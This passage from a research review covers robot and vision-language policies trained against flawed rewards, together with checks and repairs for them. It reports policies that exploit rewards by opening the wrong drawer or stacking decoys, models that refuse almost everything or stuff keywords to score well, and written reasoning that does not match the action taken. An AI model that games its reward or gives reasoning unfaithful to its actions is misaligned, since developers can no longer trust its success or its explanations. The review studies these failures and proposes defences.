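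None of this shows that retaining its knowledge keeps a policy on the intended task when the reward is flawed. All the forgetting experiments used sound rewards, or rewards based on demonstrations, and measured whether old skills remained. A policy can still recognise a middle drawer and open the upper one because training reinforced that. Luo and colleagues' frozen networks are an extreme case, since nothing in them was forgotten and wrong-object failures still came to dominate.

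Low forgetting may make a learned fault last longer. If a VLA learns on its first task that any drawer is acceptable, and later tasks barely disturb that learning, training on those tasks with a correct reward may not remove the habit. Hu and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their result if bad habits persist as well as good ones do.

A reward can also change a policy's behaviour with very little information. Hu and colleagues point out that a success-or-failure reward carries at most about one bit per rollout, so their 50,000 training rollouts supplied at most about 50,000 bits. That was enough to raise average success on the spatial tasks by 24.3 points. A reward that is wrong about one kind of object would presumably need no more information than that to shift the policy in the wrong direction.

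### Words written before the movement

Some VLAs write text before they act, and this text might serve as a safeguard. If π\*0.6 writes "pick up the coffee cup", a person can check the sub-task before the arm moves, and the arm should then pick up the cup. But the text constrains the robot only if the robot's movement depends on it.

RECAP's advantage tag $I$ follows the sub-task text $z$, so the probability of the text and the action $a$ splits into two factors:

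$$\pi(z,a\mid o,\ell,I)=\pi(z\mid o,\ell)\,\pi(a\mid z,o,\ell,I).$$

A wrong advantage therefore has no direct influence on the plan, although both factors share weights and training one could still affect the other.

A reward could presumably teach the robot a fault that does not show in its sub-task text at all. "Fold the shirt" describes a fold with the collar up or down, and "pick up the cup" fits both a gentle grip and a crushing one. If training reinforces the worse variant, the text stays the same, and someone who reads the sub-tasks will still see a sensible plan. Amin and colleagues do not report a fault of this kind.

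A robot's movement could also depart from text that specifies the right object. Most evidence on this comes from models that don't control household robots. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied a family of driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the path.

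Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one trained by imitation and one with additional reinforcement learning, on 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each matched the scene, and the researchers measured how far each planned path was from a human driver's. Reinforcement learning often brought the path closer even when the explanation had not changed or had become worse. For steering, the gains were most reliable when the explanation had also improved, so there was still a weak link between the two. The researchers describe the result as inconclusive, and the study used a small sample and a single annotator.

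They also propose a strict definition, under which words control an action only if overwriting one step of the reasoning changes the action to match. For example, if someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car's path must turn right. If the car still keeps its lane, information from the camera is reaching the action by a route that bypasses the words. Checking that the text and the action agree is easier but weaker, because a model can generate an action first and then produce text that fits it.

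The problem also appears in models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined five models that other groups had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They found that as training continued, accuracy rose but the written reasoning and the final answer increasingly disagreed.

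In one test, researchers began the models' reasoning with a false statement. Many answers were still correct even though the reasoning argued for a different option. The models that best withstood this interference also had the most inconsistent reasoning. In another test, the researchers suppressed the reasoning. Accuracy mostly changed by less than three points in either direction, and on one set of multi-step questions, two of the five models improved by more than five points. The answers on these tasks therefore depended only partly on the reasoning that preceded them.

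Zhao and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a model's reasoning agreed with its answer, and they make no claim about the model's internal computation. Their models chose from a list of options, so the results apply to robots only by analogy. A robot's movement has far more detail than a multiple-choice answer, so it can differ from the text in more ways.

A robot model's words and actions can disagree even before reinforcement learning. *Mind to Hand* reports that its pretrained model moved well in familiar settings but sometimes predicted the wrong sub-task, or produced text, predicted object locations and movements that were inconsistent with one another. The paper uses reinforcement learning to make these outputs consistent. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably make words and actions disagree. The outcome depends on whether the reward measures their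 agreement, which a success label does not.

### Bigger language models and flawed rewards

A language backbone in the reward model does not guarantee that the robot stays on the intended task either, as Robometer's confusion over drawers showed. The most direct evidence on whether such errors disappear as models grow concerns the size of the model being trained, not the size of the reward model. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters against rewards with known weaknesses.

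The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check on whether the answer mentioned things in the image. A much larger model from the same family judged which answers were reward hacking, and the table gives the percentage of these on questions with a clear correct response.

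| Size of the trained model | Form of the answer only | With reference keywords | With reference keywords and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Hacking decreased with model size under every reward, but under the weakest one it hardly changed between 8 and 32 billion parameters. With that reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. Improving the reward helped at every size, and the 2-billion-parameter model with reference keywords did better than the 4-billion-parameter model without them. The VLAs discussed so far have backbones of about 3 to 7 billion parameters, a range in which hacking was still falling steeply with size.

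Yao and colleagues also tested whether training created the bad answers or merely failed to remove them, by looking only at cases in which the trained model earned a higher reward than its starting version. In several settings, hacking was more common in these cases than overall, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from bad answers. On a separate chart task, a reward based solely on correct formatting rose to 4.7 times its original level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times.

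The added image check, the part most relevant to learned visual rewards, was meant to tie the reward to the image's content. But a model could pass it by mentioning likely objects, and hacking increased at every model size. On the chart task, where the checker was a large vision-language model instead of a keyword list, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable.

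That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the checker. The checker on the chart task was the same model that judged hacking in the main experiments. If it also judged the chart answers, part of the improvement could come from training to score well with the judge.

The study covers a single model family and no robots. A language model can learn to refuse almost everything by repeating a phrase it already knows, but a robot has to carry out a movement, so the percentages do not transfer to VLAs. The finding that a larger language backbone reduces the problem without removing it probably does transfer.

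A model's language knowledge can itself be a shortcut. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists guessing from language without using the image as a primary form of reward hacking in models that process both. If such a model supplies a robot's reward, it might infer success from the instruction and a typical-looking scene without checking whether the robot completed the task. A VLA used as the policy risks the opposite error, acting on the scene and neglecting the instruction.

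### The missing comparison

The direct test would be to train two policies on the same flawed reward, one with a language backbone and one without, and count each policy's wrong-object failures. The drawer scene with Robometer as the reward would suit this test well. Both policies would need to start with similar rates of success and wrong-object failure, because the effect of training depends heavily on those rates. In a third run, the VLA could be trained with a blank instruction to separate the effect of the words from the effect of having a larger, better-trained network.

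None of the experiments described so far combines these elements. Luo and colleagues used a flawed reward but no VLA. When Liang and colleagues trained π0 against RoboReward, the training reinforced wrong-object grasps, so the language backbone evidently did not cancel the reward's flaw. It may still have reduced the damage, but the experiment included no policy without such a backbone for comparison.

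Two other experiments varied the pretraining instead. Dong and colleagues' run started from random weights. Hu and colleagues replaced their VLA with the 12-million-parameter policy, pretrained to a similar starting performance, and it lost nearly all its ability during reinforcement learning. The second experiment is perhaps the closest to the missing test, because it compares a large pretrained VLA with a small policy under the same reward. But that reward was correct, and the two policies differed in size as well as in pretraining. The result shows that a large pretrained model can make reinforcement learning more stable, but not whether it would keep opening the middle drawer if opening any drawer earned the reward.

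## Checks and repairs

The cheapest time to catch a misspecified reward is before training, because the starting policy's own rollouts often already contain the failures that training would make more common. Luo and colleagues, whose drawer policies opened the wrong drawer more often even as their success rate rose, propose a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy from the conditions that the final evaluation will use.
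2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

Whether training favors a rollout depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of the rollouts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so its reward is compared with the average over all of them. In the stacking task, the policy picks a cube by its position, so a decoy stack replaces a target stack and its reward is compared with those of target stacks.

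The check takes 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label the rollouts by watching the videos.

Luo and colleagues ran the check in nine studies, and its prediction held in all of them. They made the predictions before training in every study except the two drawer runs on plain Robometer scores. Three of the studies are the cube placements described earlier, and the table gives the other six.

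| Task and starting policy | Reward | Mean reward, wrong-object failures | Mean reward, competing rollouts | Flagged | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer, published recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
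| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, reddish decoy in the second position | Re-rendered Robometer | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The gap between the two averages indicates the direction of the change but not its size. The gap was 0.07 for the published recipe and 0.29 for plain Robometer, although wrong-object failures rose by about the same amount with both. The gaps differ because the recipe's return has a different scale. The evidence also comes from a single team, two tasks and three starting policies.

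The check can run on real video. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score their 120 hardware trials of the starting policy. The average score was .59 for wrong-object failures, .34 for successes and .10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged Robometer.

The main weakness of comparing rewards across outcome classes is that someone has to name the failure first. In the invented shirt example, where raters overlook the collar, sorting rollouts into "folded" and "not folded" does not expose the problem. It becomes visible once someone adds the class "collar down", which has a reward of 1.2 against an average of 0.62.

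The check can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of rollouts, there is a 30% chance that 120 rollouts contain none, and a 0.6% chance that 512 contain none. The check also cannot catch failures that the policy first produces during training.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues changed the reward to stop rollouts from earning score by moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated rollout, they restore the stored state for each of the eight frames that Robometer scores, return every unnamed object to its starting pose, and render the frame again. They leave the robot and the named object where they were in that frame. Robometer then scores the edited frames with the original instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the edited video shows the arm moving in front of a drawer that stays still.

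This re-rendered reward lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from .61 to .19, while the average for successes fell only from .64 to .61. Based on the published averages, other failures scored about .20, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned more than failing in other ways.

Training on the re-rendered reward confirmed that the repair worked. In the cube placement where plain Robometer had raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%, three runs on the re-rendered reward ended with no decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the ground-truth reward. On the real arm, the re-rendered policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the plain Robometer policies, at about the same success rate. The team ran the trials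 of the re-rendered policies after the others instead of mixing them in, so a change in the set-up could have affected the comparison.

Three further experiments show why simpler fixes fall short:

- **Rendering again without the reset.** The three stacking runs ended with 47, 88 and 91 decoy stacks in 128 rollouts, so the improvement came from the reset and not from the second rendering.
- **Giving no reward if any unnamed object moves.** With a limit of 1 mm, success in the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 of 512 rollouts. The arm had nudged another drawer further than that in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule took the reward away from nearly everything worth learning.
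- **Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction.** Luo and colleagues took Robometer's score for "open the middle drawer" and subtracted its score for "open the top drawer". Naming the top drawer raises the scores of rollouts that opened the middle one, so the difference ranked successes below wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of .19.

The re-rendered reward needs a simulator, and a simulator that can put a drawer back can also measure how far the middle drawer opened. In the drawer task, measuring this directly worked just as well as re-rendering. Re-rendering lets developers list only the objects named in each instruction instead of writing a success formula for every task. For an instruction such as "clear the table", which covers every object on the table, the reset would have nothing to put back.

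The edit also hides side effects. A rollout that opens both drawers looks like a clean success once the upper one is back in place, so this reward does not discourage the policy from disturbing other objects.

### Outcome labels, fresh negatives and hard negatives

Luo and colleagues also trained a verifier, a small classifier that predicts success from the policy's camera features. For the drawer task, they trained it on 384 simulator-labelled rollouts, 91 of them successes. Policies they had already optimised during development produced 288 of the rollouts. Some of those policies had been optimised against a learned reward, so the training data included the kind of rollout that a policy produces once it exploits a reward.

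The verifier gave the second starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .05, below the overall average of .12. Six training runs with the verifier alone as the reward raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.2 points, though the second change was too small to distinguish from zero. Multiplying Robometer's score by the verifier's raised success by 15.5 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 0.6, so the large reward model added nothing measurable to a classifier trained on a few hundred labels. Robometer alone had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8.

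The verifier works for only one task, and the number of labels depends on that task. The stacking verifiers used 456 or 2,536 labels. Luo and colleagues also froze the verifier before training, so a longer run might produce rollouts that it wrongly accepts.

An older method addresses that problem by retraining the classifier as the policy changes. VICE (*Variational Inverse Control with Events*), which Fu, Singh and colleagues published in 2018, starts from examples of the finished task. It uses the policy's own rollouts as negative examples and keeps updating the classifier during training. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, its ideal output for a situation $s$ is

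$$D(s)=\frac{q(s)}{q(s)+\pi(s)},$$

where $q(s)$ is how often $s$ occurs among the success examples and $\pi(s)$ is how often it occurs in the policy's rollouts. An open upper drawer with a closed middle one never occurs among the examples, so $q(s)=0$, and its score drops to zero once the policy starts producing it and the classifier retrains. No one has to name the failure in advance.

The formula also shows two weaknesses. The policy's successes are also labeled as negatives, so when its final states match the examples, even a perfect result scores only one half. If some example shirts have their collars down, $q(s)$ is above zero for that defect, and the classifier keeps rewarding it.

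Later work has moved towards larger models and explicit use of failures. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 project that used vision-language models as success detectors, and *Adapt2Reward* (2024), which uses prompts based on failures to adapt a visual reward. In RECAP, people provide a similar update by labelling new rollouts in every round.

Luo and colleagues recommend training general reward models on hard negatives, meaning videos in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene, but they didn't train such a model. Robometer was already trained on mismatched pairs and RoboReward on rewritten instructions, which are negatives of a sort, and both models still confused the drawers, so the type of negative probably matters more than the number.

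A label-free method that also uses negatives shows what can go wrong. Koussios and colleagues fine-tune a visual reward during policy training with the loss

$$L=\beta\,\text{std}\big(r(o),r(o^+_1),\dots\big)-(1-\beta)\,\text{std}\big(r(o),r(o^-_1),\dots\big).$$

Here $o$ is a camera image. The $o^+$ are altered versions that should earn the same reward, such as a mirror image of a balanced pole, and the $o^-$ are images that should earn a different one. The loss narrows the spread of rewards across the $o^+$ and widens it across the $o^-$. On two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target and repositioning a cube, the reward moved closer to the true one. For the reaching task, a standard measure of its distance from the true reward fell from 0.344 to 0.313.

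But a spread doesn't show which video scored higher. With a single negative, the second term depends only on $|r(o)-r(o^-)|$, so it improves just as much if the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one. Koussios and colleagues did not test wrong-object failures. A hard negative for the drawer task would need a label or a ranking that identifies the better video.

### Watching and interrupting the training run

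Once training starts, the best warning comes from a measurement that the reward doesn't depend on. This can be simple for a known failure. If wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 25%, 100 labelled rollouts from before the rise and 100 from after will differ by about two standard errors, which is enough to raise suspicion.

A broad set of standard measurements helps catch failures that nobody has thought of. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores finished simulator rollouts on eight kinds of violation, including excessive contact force, moving objects that aren't part of the task, tilting a held object too far, and collisions of the arm with itself. The limits, such as 200 newtons of contact force and 5 mm of movement, come from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar references, not from the policies under test. Each task uses only the limits that make sense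 for it, so a robot putting a bottle into a wine rack may tilt the bottle.

Fifteen policies averaged more than 90% success on the LIBERO tasks, and each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its rollouts. The comparison included two VLAs fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which succeeded in 93.0% and 97.1% of rollouts. For each of them, 20.0% of all rollouts succeeded but broke a limit, compared with 21.4% for π0.5, which was trained by imitation. The two reinforcement-learning policies therefore did not stand out as worse, but Fan and colleagues did not measure them before that fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show what it changed.

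Such measurements need a baseline. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a limit. Either the task requires that contact or the limit is wrong, and the violation rate alone isn't enough to tell which. The simulator's contact forces may also be inaccurate.

Fan and colleagues then used the measurements to train π0.5. From 1,600 rollouts they built 607 pairs in which the robot succeeded twice from the same starting state, once within the limits and once not, and trained the policy to prefer the safer rollout. The share of rollouts within the limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels alone can't be used to train this preference, because both rollouts in each pair succeed. But once developers train on a measurement, it is no longer an independent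 check, so they need another one to find out whether the policy has learned to satisfy the limits in an unintended way.

**Early stopping.** Stopping training sooner or taking smaller steps is a weak defence. Luo and colleagues evaluated the Robometer runs from the second starting policy every ten training rounds. The table shows the KL divergence from the starting policy per decision.

| Round | KL divergence (nats) | Success, change in points | Wrong-object failures, change in points |
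|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Wrong-object failures rose along with success from the first evaluation, so no stopping point preserved the gain in success without adding some of these failures. Stopping early protects against the later collapse, in which the highest-scoring failure becomes dominant and success falls. To anticipate that collapse, developers need to measure success independently of the reward model.

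**Human intervention.** An operator who sees the arm reach for the upper drawer can take over before it opens, so the reward model never scores the false success and training doesn't reinforce it. But the operator has to be present and can only stop what looks wrong at the time. Folding a shirt with the collar down, for example, looks like ordinary folding. RECAP and EXPO-FT both use human corrections, but neither Amin and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues describe a test of whether corrections can offset a reward known to be flawed.

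### Constraints with an explicit cost

Some unwanted behaviour is easier to forbid than to leave out of a reward. Safe reinforcement learning gives the policy a separate cost for violations and a limit $b$ on the average cost. Training then solves

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\theta)-\lambda\big(J_c(\theta)-b\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the average return, $J_c$ is the average cost and $\lambda$ is the price of a violation. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it stays within it, so developers don't have to guess the right penalty beforehand.

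SafeVLA applies this to household robots in simulation. Zhang and colleagues define five hazards: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation adds 1 to the cost. The table compares three policies trained with reinforcement learning: one for task performance alone, one with reward shaping, which builds safety into the reward, and one with the constraint. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average cost per rollout.

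| Task | Task reward only | Reward shaping | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Compared with the task reward alone, the constraint cut the total cost across the three tasks by 84% and slightly raised success on each. Reward shaping lowered both cost and success on two tasks.

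The limit applies to the average, so a policy with 99 clean rollouts and one that costs 100 has an average cost of just 1. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, aim at the worst moment instead. They define a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative when the robot violates a constraint, and estimate

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t),$$

the lowest margin on the way ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible from situation $s$. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives distant moments less weight. Training estimates a similar value for each action and uses it as a switch. If the policy's action leaves a safe way to continue, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise it uses only the safety estimate and pushes the policy towards safer actions.

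In five simulated environments, this raised the share of rollouts that reached the goal without a violation by an average of 13 percentage points over SafeVLA's method. On the hardest SafeVLA task, finding an object and picking it up, the share rose from 34% to 49%, and the cost fell from 9.0 to 5.5. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions in their main results average about 47%.

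The safety cost can be misspecified too. None of SafeVLA's five hazards covers crushing the target object, so a policy can crush it without exceeding the cost limit. Writing a tighter rule is no easier than writing a good reward. For example, a cost for moving any other drawer by 1 mm would have penalised nearly every success in the drawer task.

Tayal and Nambi avoid hand-written costs by having an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model rate each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. They weight the answers by hand and calibrate the total against one label per rollout for whether anything unsafe happened. When they replaced these ratings with a plain collision signal and kept the algorithm the same, a small wheeled robot's success fell from 54% to 31% and its cost from 6.9 to 2.8. On the find-and-pick-up task,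 success rose from 49% to 60% and cost from 5.5 to 7.1.

The rating model belongs to the same Qwen3-VL family as Robometer and RoboReward, so it may share their difficulty with spatial relations. If it overlooks a hazard, the policy receives no penalty. Tayal and Nambi also found that smaller rating models failed on rare kinds of frames, which is where many accidents would occur. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains against a collision risk predicted by a video world model. This avoids real or simulated accidents, but a policy can gain reward from actions whose risk the model underestimates.

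A constraint can also act after training, while the robot is running. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective and leaves behaviour dependent on the model's probabilistic outputs, so it adds a separate constraint layer to the VLA. This layer can catch dangerous movements that training failed to remove, whatever reward produced them. It can't correct a wrong goal, because a robot can open the wrong drawer without violating a collision constraint.
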